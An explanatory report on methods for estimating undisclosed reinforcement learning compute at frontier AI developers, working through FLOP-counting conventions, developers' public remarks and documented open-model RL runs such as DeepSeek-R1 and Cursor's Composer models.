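# Estimating Undisclosed Reinforcement Learning Compute at Frontier AI Developers

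## What is RL compute, and why must outsiders estimate it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of language model training in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempts that scored well. RL compute is the amount of calculation this stage uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. The RL stage produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 made the term popular in late 2024, and all the leading developers now sell such models, but very few disclose how much compute the RL stage took.

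The amount of RL compute matters for forecasting AI progress. The research institute Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that if RL was still small next to the rest of training, developers could scale it up very quickly for a while, but progress might slow once it caught up with their total compute. The amount also matters for regulation, because some laws set thresholds in FLOP.

### How a reasoning model comes about

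A language model is a network of numerical weights, or parameters, that reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining sets those weights by having the model predict the next token across a very large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues this training on a much smaller set of demonstrations, such as questions paired with good answers. Many developers add a "midtraining" stage on curated text between the two. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that all of these stages fit the model to existing text and differ only in their data.

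In RL, the model generates its own training data. For each problem it usually produces several rollouts, which are complete attempts from prompt to final answer or action, and a checker scores each one. For mathematics the checker may compare the final answer with a known solution, for code it can run tests, and for an essay or legal research it may be another language model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Each batch contained eight attempts at each of 256 puzzles, or 2,048 rollouts.

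The trainer then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. Song and colleagues' system weights each correct rollout by the inverse of the model's success rate on that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 4 and the six failures get zero; if all eight fail, the problem contributes nothing to the update. A widely used alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout against the average of its group, so failures also affect the update, but only when some attempts in the group score higher than others. The model's updated weights go back to the machines that generate rollouts, and the loop repeats, often thousands of times.

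Models learn more than reasoning in this loop. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless among the things models learn in the RL stage. An estimate of "reasoning training" may therefore miss some RL.

### What developers publish and what they withhold

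A new model's benchmark scores and price per token are public, but the figures needed to calculate its RL compute are much harder to find. These are its parameter count, the number of tokens it generated in training, and how many chips were used and for how long. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only maker of the new reasoning models to have shared detailed information on training methods or compute allocation, so it relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies. Epoch AI likewise treated DeepSeek as the main exception to this lack of disclosure, alongside less prominent models from Nvidia and Microsoft.

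The usual reason for secrecy is competition. When OpenAI published a record of its pretraining progress in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve in December. Both disclosures concern pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before RL begins, so neither helps outsiders estimate RL compute.

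Anthropic went further that same day. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and acknowledged that disclosing this had a competitive downside, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He later clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL, according to a LessWrong post by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The figure is a total with no breakdown by stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that the public should be able to follow how labs allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures.

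### Three quantities under one name

RL compute is hard to estimate partly because people use the term for different things. Its narrow and most common meaning is the compute used in the final RL run, which covers the generating, scoring and updating that turned a particular pretrained model into the one on sale. Post-training compute is broader and covers everything done to the model after pretraining, including SFT. The total research and development (R&D) compute a company uses for RL is broader in a different way, because it includes abandoned runs, tests of new reward schemes and small-scale trials of problems that were left out of the final mix.

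The line between the final RL run and post-training can be blurry. Some developers first fine-tune on long chains of reasoning written by a stronger model, and then need only a short RL stage. Epoch AI concluded that this makes it unclear what "reasoning compute" should include, and added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures its own figure.

Developing a model can cost far more than its final training run. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters further trained an open model for legal and tax work. It puts the chip cost of the final three-week run below $450,000 and the total cost of development at about $40 million. The total is roughly 90 times the chip cost, but this ratio overstates the difference in compute because the total also covers staff, domain experts and vendors. Still, the team attributes most of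 the total to research, engineering and experimentation that it can reuse.

Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for R&D. Epoch AI's rule of thumb from 2025 equates about $6 million of rented chip time with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, half of Anthropic's bill would buy around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, at least twenty times what most of its 2026 models needed. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because prices and chips have changed since 2025 and the spending also covers pretraining research. Even so, someone who takes a statement about R&D spending to describe one RL run could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

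### Counting by operations

There are two standard ways to estimate a run's compute. The first uses the model's number of active parameters, N, and the number of rollout tokens, T. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token. In mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parts, N is much smaller than the total number of parameters.

Generating a token requires one forward pass through the network. The pass uses each active weight in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 2N operations, and generating all the rollouts takes about 2NT. The trainer then runs the rollouts through the network again, which takes another 2NT, and makes a backward pass to compute how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, or 4NT. The update therefore takes about 6NT operations, and generation and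 update together take about 8NT.

Many RL methods add a reference model, a frozen copy of the pre-RL model. The trainer compares the probabilities the two models assign to each token and penalises the model being trained for diverging too far from the reference. Running the reference model adds a forward pass (2NT), bringing the total to 10NT. Shen and colleagues derive both totals, and *sGPO* (2026) gives the same breakdown. Some implementations also need a separate pass to recompute the probabilities that the model assigned when it generated the rollouts, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a total of 12N per token for these. For comparison, pretraining takes 6N per token.

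These formulas omit the attention computation, which grows with the length of the text because each new token must attend to all the earlier ones. The omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that a detailed calculation gave a result only about 6% higher than the simple one. They recommend more detailed formulas when most training happens on sequences above 100,000 tokens, a length that rollouts from software agents can reach.

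*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, reports a run of 50 RL steps, with 128 problems per step, 8 rollouts per problem and an average of 4,200 tokens per rollout. Multiplying these gives T ≈ 215 million tokens. The model has about 7 billion parameters and the run used no reference model, so the total is 8 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.15 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about a ten-millionth of 10^26.

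### Counting by hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that the job achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data, for memory and for one another. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives this formula as C = N · L · H · U (confusingly, N there stands for the number of chips) and allows it as well as the operations method. In one of its examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of time on H100s, Nvidia chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

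For the 7-billion-parameter run above, suppose the log recorded eight H100s in use for 5,000 seconds, a little under an hour and a half, at 30% utilisation. Rounding the peak to 10^15 FLOP/s gives 8 × 5,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. This matches the earlier estimate exactly only because the log figures were invented to do so. Across 23 real models whose makers disclosed enough for both methods, Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

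In practice, the methods differ in the information they need. Parameter and token counts are trade secrets, whereas a large cluster is hard to hide and its size often becomes public. But utilisation is seldom public, and an outsider who guesses 40% when the truth is 20% will get an estimate twice the true figure. In ordinary language-model training, utilisation ranges from about 20% to 60%, but it can differ in RL.

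### What changes the total

Number format is a common source of error. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with coarser 8-bit ones, and an H100 performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second. RL runs often mix the two, generating rollouts in 8-bit and updating the weights in 16-bit. This does not affect the operations method, which counts every operation equally whatever its precision, as does the European Commission. In the hardware method, an estimator who multiplies an assumed utilisation by the 8-bit peak gets about twice the compute that the 16-bit peak would give. A developer with good logs avoids the problem, because measured utilisation falls when the peak in the denominator doubles. Outsiders mostly assume a utilisation, so their estimate depends directly on which peak they choose.

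Estimators must also decide whether to count the compute used by judge models. If a judge as large as the model under training reads every rollout, it adds another 2NT, and more if it writes out its reasoning before giving a grade. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* omits judge calls. Some RL methods also train a value model, which predicts how well an unfinished rollout will turn out, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) has separate terms for the policy, reference, reward and value models. The Commission lets providers omit the compute used to *train* reward and value models, but its general rule that providers should count all compute contributing to a model's capabilities seems to include the compute used to *run* them. Erben and colleagues explicitly distinguish between training and running for frozen judges.

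Discarded rollouts can matter more than either. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, so many trainers drop the group before the update. Those tokens use 2N FLOP each for generation but not the 6N for training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts sampled and trained tokens separately. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trained an agent with 8 billion parameters, generation took 89% of the FLOP and training 11%. Those shares imply that only about 4% as many tokens went through the update as through generation, partly because the generation count includes text the agent read as well as text it wrote. Total compute was about 2.2N per token in that count, so applying 8NT to it would have given an estimate more than three times too high.

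The official rules are not entirely consistent on whether these rollouts count. If a provider generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic data and keeps 10, the Commission wants all 100 counted. Erben and colleagues would let providers exclude computation whose outputs never feed into a weight update, which on a strict reading includes dropped rollouts.

Applied to the small run above, the conventions give the following totals.

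| Counting convention | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Half the rollouts dropped before the update, no reference model (5NT) | 0.8 × 10^19 |
| Generation and update of all rollouts (8NT) | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| The same, plus a reference model or an equally large judge (10NT) | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| Reference model and a separate probability pass (12NT) | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Hardware method, 8-bit peak, 30% utilisation assumed | 2.4 × 10^19 |

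### Ceilings, floors and central estimates

Estimates of RL compute also differ in whether they give a ceiling, a floor or a best guess. A ceiling is a value that the truth cannot exceed if certain premises hold. For the eight H100s, setting utilisation to 100% gives 4 × 10^19 FLOP at the 16-bit peak, and no 16-bit job could have done more in 5,000 seconds. A floor is a minimum. Generating 215 million tokens with that model took at least 2NT, or 3 × 10^18 FLOP, whatever the trainer did afterwards. The central estimate, 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, is a best guess between the two and depends on assumptions that could be wrong in either direction. If the number of chips is itself a rumour, assuming full utilisation gives only a high guess, which the true value could exceed.

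A bound on compute for one of the three scopes can also apply to another, depending on which is broader. The final RL run is part of a model's whole training, so McCandlish's upper bound of 10^26 FLOP on training compute is also an upper bound on RL compute for the models it covers. It does not limit the compute Anthropic used for RL research. A lower bound on the final run is also a lower bound on post-training and R&D compute, since both include that run.

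These numbers all come from multiplication, so orders of magnitude (factors of ten) are their natural scale. Suppose an estimate has four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of two. If all four err in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 16; if the errors are independent, a factor of about four is typical. The Commission asks developers, who have their own logs, for accuracy within 30%. Outsiders can't promise that, but many purposes don't require it. Erben and colleagues observe that doubling a 2 × 10^25 run to 4 × 10^25 makes little difference when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, and the documented RL runs of open models span more than three orders of magnitude.

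For the same reason, the sensible midpoint of a range from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP is 10^25, which is ten times the lower end and a tenth of the upper end. The ordinary average, about 5 × 10^25, is about fifty times the lower end and half the upper end.

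## What do developers' public remarks establish?

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave dollar figures for the RL stage in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that spending on this stage was "small for all players" and that spending "$1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He added that companies were working very quickly to scale it up to "hundreds of millions and billions". A few months later, Epoch AI used this passage as one of its few hints about the size of closed models' RL runs.

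### What Amodei said and what he could know

Amodei tied neither figure to a model. They may be roughly what developers had spent by then, or they may only illustrate how much a tenfold increase could achieve at that stage. The essay gives some reason to think they are illustrative. A few paragraphs earlier, he explains scaling with imaginary round numbers: a $1M model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10M model that solves 40% and a $100M model that solves 60%. He words a real cost differently, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took "a few $10M's" to train and declining to be more exact. Epoch AI could not tell whether he had a specific model in mind.

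Even read literally, his remark sets no upper limit on RL spending, because going from $0.1M to $1M could bring huge gains even if some company had already spent $5M. The larger sums he expected later support a firmer conclusion. If companies were still working up to hundreds of millions of dollars, then as far as he knew, none had come close to spending that much on RL.

Amodei's description of RL spending as "small for all players" is first-hand testimony about Anthropic and an educated guess about other companies. He runs Anthropic and would have known its RL spending in detail, but he was a well-informed outsider to the rest, and the essay is fairly open about this. He writes "I can only speak for Anthropic" when he compares training costs, and says that nobody can determine everything about DeepSeek's models from the outside. He also hedges when he writes that R1 and OpenAI's o1 "appear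 to be at similar scale" and that producing R1 from V3, its pretrained base model, was "probably very cheap".

A looser version of Amodei's remark, that RL runs of that period cost "millions" of dollars, goes beyond what he wrote. A $5M run would cost five times his higher figure and fifty times his lower one. The looser version could still be true, since "small" has no fixed upper limit, but it needs another source. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) does not supply one, because its figures for GPT-4.5, $2 million for post-training and $200 million for pretraining, are illustrative. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's cost loosely, by comparison with an estimate for another company's model, and the $2 million matches its rule of thumb that most models before late 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Post-training also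 includes more than RL.

### From dollars to FLOP

Converting a dollar figure to FLOP requires a rental price, a chip speed and a utilisation rate. Epoch AI uses $2 per GPU-hour and about 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. At that price, $1M buys 500,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 billion GPU-seconds. Multiplying by 10^15 FLOP/s gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP at full utilisation.

Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation when it converted the GPU-hours of an Nvidia RL run to FLOP. It noted that large training runs tend to reach 30–40%, but that RL could be different. At 30%, $1M buys about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation may well be lower in RL, because chips generating text one token at a time often spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. At 5–20% utilisation, $1M buys 0.9 × 10^23 to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

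| Spending at $2 per GPU-hour | 5% utilisation | 20% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1M | 9 × 10^21 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| $1M | 9 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| $5M | 4.5 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| $200M | 1.8 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| $1B | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |

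The 100% column is an upper bound only at the stated price and number format. A company would get twice as much compute for the same money if it paid $1 per GPU-hour or, in theory, if it generated its rollouts in 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI equates "hundreds of millions" of dollars with more than 10^26 FLOP by scaling up its rule of thumb, based on DeepSeek-V3, that $6 million buys 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate of 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $200 million buys 10^26 FLOP. This agrees with the 30% column, but it isn't an independent check on that column for RL, because the V3 figures imply a utilisation of about 28% and V3's compute went almost entirely into pretraining. If RL ran at 5% utilisation, a developer would need about $1.1 billion to reach 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's FLOP estimate is therefore good to an order of magnitude, and more likely to be too high than too low for chips of that generation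 and price.

For Anthropic, the inference can go a little further than Epoch AI took it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost of "a few $10M's", taken as $30M, corresponds to roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation. If Amodei was comparing RL spending with costs like that when he called it small, and small means a tenth or less, Anthropic's RL runs in January 2025 were probably below 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a guess rather than a bound, because it depends on how one reads the word "small". It still allows for runs that cost several times $1M.

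### The o1-to-o3 chart

Other remarks give only a ratio, not an amount. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its April 2025 announcement of o3 that it had retraced the path of pretraining, "this time in RL", and had added an order of magnitude of training compute. The presenters of the launch livestream showed a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. The chart places the final version of o3 at ten times the compute of o1. Neither the chart nor the presenters specified which compute the axis measured.

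Epoch AI reads the chart's axis as RL compute, because reading it as total training compute has implausible implications. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25% on AIME. If the axis showed total training compute and o3's total were 10^26 FLOP, that early o1 would have trained on 10^22 FLOP, about a four-thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Frontier models struggled with AIME until late 2024, and a model with so little training would have had almost no chance of solving a quarter of the problems. The total-compute reading would also mean that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 and stopped pretraining at a different point each time, which would be odd. If the axis shows RL compute, the points could be versions of the model saved during RL. The written announcement also supports this reading, since it attributes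 the extra order of magnitude to RL.

The advantage of ratios over absolute figures is that most counting conventions cancel. If OpenAI counted compute for o1 and o3 in the same way, an outsider does not need to know whether it included discarded rollouts or a reference model. Model size may cancel too. Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, states that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If this is right for o1 and o3, ten times the compute means roughly ten times as many rollout tokens.

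The chart doesn't show the size of either run, so estimating o3's RL compute requires an absolute figure for one of the two models. If o1's RL run cost $0.1M, at 30% utilisation, it took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP and o3's took 5 × 10^23. If o1's run matched Epoch AI's estimate for R1, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, o3's took about 6 × 10^24. If o1's run had already reached 10^25 FLOP, o3's would have reached 10^26, level with the largest training runs of the time. The chart is equally consistent with all three scenarios. Any error in the figure assumed for o1 carries over to the estimate for o3, as does any rounding in "an order of magnitude".

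### Cursor's comparison with pretraining

Some developers have compared RL with pretraining instead of with an earlier model. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer models by applying a great deal of RL on coding tasks to an existing pretrained model. According to the agency Digital Applied, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further for Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, than for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model. It also reports that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base. The analytics site Plushcap summarizes Cursor's announcement on its *Introducing Composer 1.5* page, which includes the twentyfold increase but not the comparison with pretraining.

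Together, the two ratios imply a minimum for Composer 1. If Composer 1.5's post-training compute was nearly all RL and at least equaled the pretraining total, then Composer 1's RL took at least 5% of that total. Kourabi and Patel put two much larger developers in the same region, with post-training at around 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. Cursor seems to have moved from a typical proportion to an unusually high one between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5.

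The minimum reinforcement learning compute implied by "more than pretraining" depends on how much compute the base model took to pretrain. Pretraining a model with 3 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6NT ≈ 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens. With 30 billion active parameters and the same number of tokens, the minimum is ten times higher.

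Training compute is easier to estimate for Cursor's later model, because its base model is public. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, names the base as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and states that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into "additional training and RL". If the other 15% went into pretraining the base, Cursor's own training used about 5.7 times as much compute as that pretraining (85/15).

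Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so each trillion tokens of pretraining took about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If Moonshot used between 15 and 30 trillion tokens, the base model took 2.9 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor added roughly 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Cursor's range includes continued pretraining before RL, so it is an upper bound on the RL compute, provided that the token assumption and the reading of the 85% figure are correct. It is still far more useful than any estimate from the o3 chart alone.

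According to the announcement, Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were also training a much larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the same assumptions give around 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the whole model, but there is no indication of how much of that will be RL.

Cursor's proportions should not be assumed to hold at OpenAI or Google. Cursor started from a model that another company had paid to pretrain, and its product has to be good at one kind of work. A developer that pays for both stages and sells a general model has different reasons for spending its next dollar of compute on one stage or the other. Composer still shows that using several times the compute of pretraining on RL and related training can be worth the money to at least one developer.

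### Weighing a remark

Remarks about RL go out of date unusually fast. Epoch AI noted that o3 came out four months after o1. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, a published figure would be too low by a factor of 1,000 after a year. Growth could not stay that fast for long, but even a few months made a difference in 2025. In June, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described the labs' RL spending as generally small, especially next to pretraining. In July, xAI announced that it had run RL for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale", on over ten times the compute used before. Amodei's figures are for January 2025, during a phase that he said was about to end.

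A remark's scope matters as much as its date, and it often changes when others repeat the remark. For example, Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports xAI's tenfold increase as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, whereas R&D World reports that an xAI co-founder credited the company's cluster with ten times the RL compute of any rival model. An estimator who picked the wrong baseline would misjudge every other company in the comparison.

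Figures for a whole company's compute can also be mistaken for figures about a single training run. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, shows a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. These are shares of all the two companies' compute, including experiments and abandoned runs, and the later quarters are projections, so they don't establish that a typical model now gets eight times as much RL as pretraining. They are compatible with final runs of modest size, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has put most of the company's 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP in total. Some of the post-training and RL compute may not count as RL under a narrow definition.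 Lambert's list of its uses includes language models that grade the rollouts and systems that monitor the model's reasoning. By OpenAI's figure, this monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers.

People inside a company know its training runs, and claims about those runs become less reliable the further the source is from them. Kourabi and Patel's percentages for Qwen and Gemini are analysts' estimates, but readers could easily mistake them for disclosures when someone quotes them without the names. Cursor has logs of its own training, but for Kimi K2.5's pretraining it presumably relies on what Moonshot has made public.

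Developers' motives could also bias their remarks upward or downward. Amodei was arguing that R1 had not weakened the case for restricting chip exports to China. Saying that RL was still cheap helped him explain how DeepSeek could match o1 with limited resources, and saying that it would soon be expensive helped him argue that access to chips would soon be decisive. Both claims could still be true, and Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million for R1's RL run fits the first one well. Companies launching a product have the opposite incentive, since a huge RL run makes good advertising. Their ratios probably err on the high side, if only because they choose a favorable baseline.

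Finally, some remarks include numbers that cannot be converted to FLOP. For example, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The compute for those tasks depends on how many times the model attempted each one and how long the attempts were. A single rollout in Cursor's training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

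## What do open models' disclosed RL runs imply about closed models?

The technical reports of some open models include the number of chips an RL run used and how long it lasted, details that executives seldom mention. To estimate a closed model's RL compute, outsiders find an open model that is about as capable and assume that the two took similar amounts of RL. The figures for the open models are fairly reliable, but the assumption is much less so, and research on how RL scales gives several reasons to doubt it.

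### The documented runs

Most of the FLOP figures in the table again assume 30% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit peak, which is the same for the H800 and H200. For the B200 and GB200, the peak is 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The Thomson Reuters figure uses the company's own estimate of its utilisation. The Composer figures combine Cursor's ratios with the earlier assumption that Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5 on 15 to 30 trillion tokens.

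| RL run | Chips | GPU-hours | Approximate FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 512 H800 | 101,000 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, its own stages | 512 H800 | 41,000 | 4 × 10^22 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, total with R1-Zero and data creation | 512 H800 | 147,000 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 5.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 576 H100 | 140,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 0.4% |
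| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model (October 2025) | GB200 | 100,000 | 2.4 × 10^23 | – |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (November 2025) | about 200 | 134,000 | 1.5 × 10^23, if H100s | – |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | – | – | at most 0.9–1.7 × 10^25 | at most 300% |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | – | – | at most 1.6–3.3 × 10^25 | at most 570% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large (August 2026) | up to 256 B200 | 50,500 | 2.0 × 10^23 | about 7%, if the base saw 30 trillion tokens |
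| Evon v3.3 (October 2026) | H200 | 763 | 8 × 10^20 | – |

DeepSeek's hours come from a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, and creating fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $294,000. V3, the base of both models, took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours to pretrain, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

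*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of pretraining compute, which is 100,000 GPU-hours divided by 2.664 million. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives about 5% for R1 because it counts all 147,000 hours. Both percentages compare GPU-hours. If the chips reached only half the utilisation in RL that they did in pretraining, the percentages would be half as large when measured in FLOP.

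If we count only RL on the released weights, R1's final RL run was smaller than either percentage implies, because R1's weights do not descend from R1-Zero's. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's pretrained weights on a few thousand examples, ran a first stage of RL and used rejection sampling to collect more fine-tuning data. It then returned to the pretrained weights, fine-tuned them on the larger dataset and ran a second stage of RL. Only this second stage, of 1,700 steps, directly trained the released weights, and it used only part of R1's 41,000 hours. A broader definition would put the total above 147,000 hours, because that figure leaves out preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

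Nvidia's RL run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra was about as large as DeepSeek's total. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) gives 140,000 H100-hours on 576 chips, or roughly ten days. The run was a much smaller fraction of pretraining compute than DeepSeek's because Nvidia derived the model from Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. The paper also mentions more than 90% GPU utilisation, but in a passage about fitting the job into memory. Using that figure in the hardware formula would triple the compute estimate.

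Chen and colleagues list the chips and seconds for each stage of Thomson's training. The two RL stages lasted about eight days in all, and 13% of their FLOP went to chips running judge models. The utilisation figures, 35% for one stage and 56% for the other, come from training a smaller Thomson model, where they varied a good deal. If utilisation were 30% in both stages, the RL total would fall from 2.0 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This total covers only the RL that Thomson Reuters added. The company started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which was already a reasoning model and had presumably been through a substantial RL run of its own.

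Evon v3.3, from the Indian company Gnani.AI, is at the bottom of the range. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports 763 H200-hours for the released model's RL run, which lasted only 40 steps. That is 1.4% of the roughly 53,000 hours recorded for the model, a total that excludes tests, failed runs and experimental branches. Even so, RL improved the model's mathematics and science.

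Cursor's two models, which are closed but built on an open base, are at the top. Digital Applied quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base. Cursor's own training therefore took about three times as much compute as the base. As with Composer 2.5, this is only an upper bound on RL compute.

MiniMax reportedly ran RL for its M1 model on 512 H800s for three weeks, which would be about 258,000 GPU-hours, or 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP at 30% utilisation. DeepSeek's post-training for V3.2 reportedly cost more than 10% as much as its pretraining, about twice the share for R1, although that figure covers more than RL.

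Many of the runs are similar in size. R1-Zero, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Olmo and Thomson all fall between 100,000 and 140,000 H100-hours, with Thomson's 50,500 B200-hours converted to about 114,000 H100-hours based on peak speed. The most likely reason is that the developers had similar budgets. Each used a few hundred chips for one to four weeks, and a company with a hundred thousand chips has no reason to stop at the same point. Cursor may have used around a hundred times as much compute as these runs.

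### From R1 to o1 to o3

To estimate a closed model's RL compute, an outsider picks an open model of similar ability and adjusts for the known differences:

closed run ≈ open run × ratio of active parameters × ratio of rollout tokens

If the closed developer has also published how much it scaled up RL for its next model, multiplying the earlier model's estimate by that ratio gives an estimate for the next one.

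Epoch AI proposed R1 as a baseline for OpenAI's o1 because the two had very similar benchmark scores. The first adjustment to that baseline is for model size. R1 has 37 billion active parameters. OpenAI has not published o1's number, but Epoch AI thought o1 was probably larger, since it cost much more to run.

The second adjustment is for rollout tokens. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each amount to about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek initially capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens and doubled the cap at step 8,200, after which scores and response lengths jumped. The released model's typical response therefore overstates the average length during training. Length is even harder to match for models that write software. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model learns to summarise its progress and carry on, so a single attempt can process more text than fits in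 its context window.

The last step multiplies by ten, the ratio OpenAI gave for o3's compute to o1's. The table works through three cases. The factors for size and tokens are illustrative guesses, and the baseline is the compute for either R1's own stages or those stages plus R1-Zero.

| Case | R1 baseline, FLOP | Size factor | Token factor | o1, FLOP | o3, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 × 10^22 | 1 | 1 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^23 |
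| Middle | 1.5 × 10^23 | 2 | 1 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| High | 1.5 × 10^23 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The three cases for o3 differ by a factor of almost 40, and the earlier figure of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, based on an outside estimate for R1, falls inside that range. All three put o3's RL compute well below that of the largest training runs of the time, as Epoch AI also concluded. But none of them is a bound, because OpenAI could have used five times as many tokens as the high case assumes, or found a way to train o1 with fewer tokens than DeepSeek needed.

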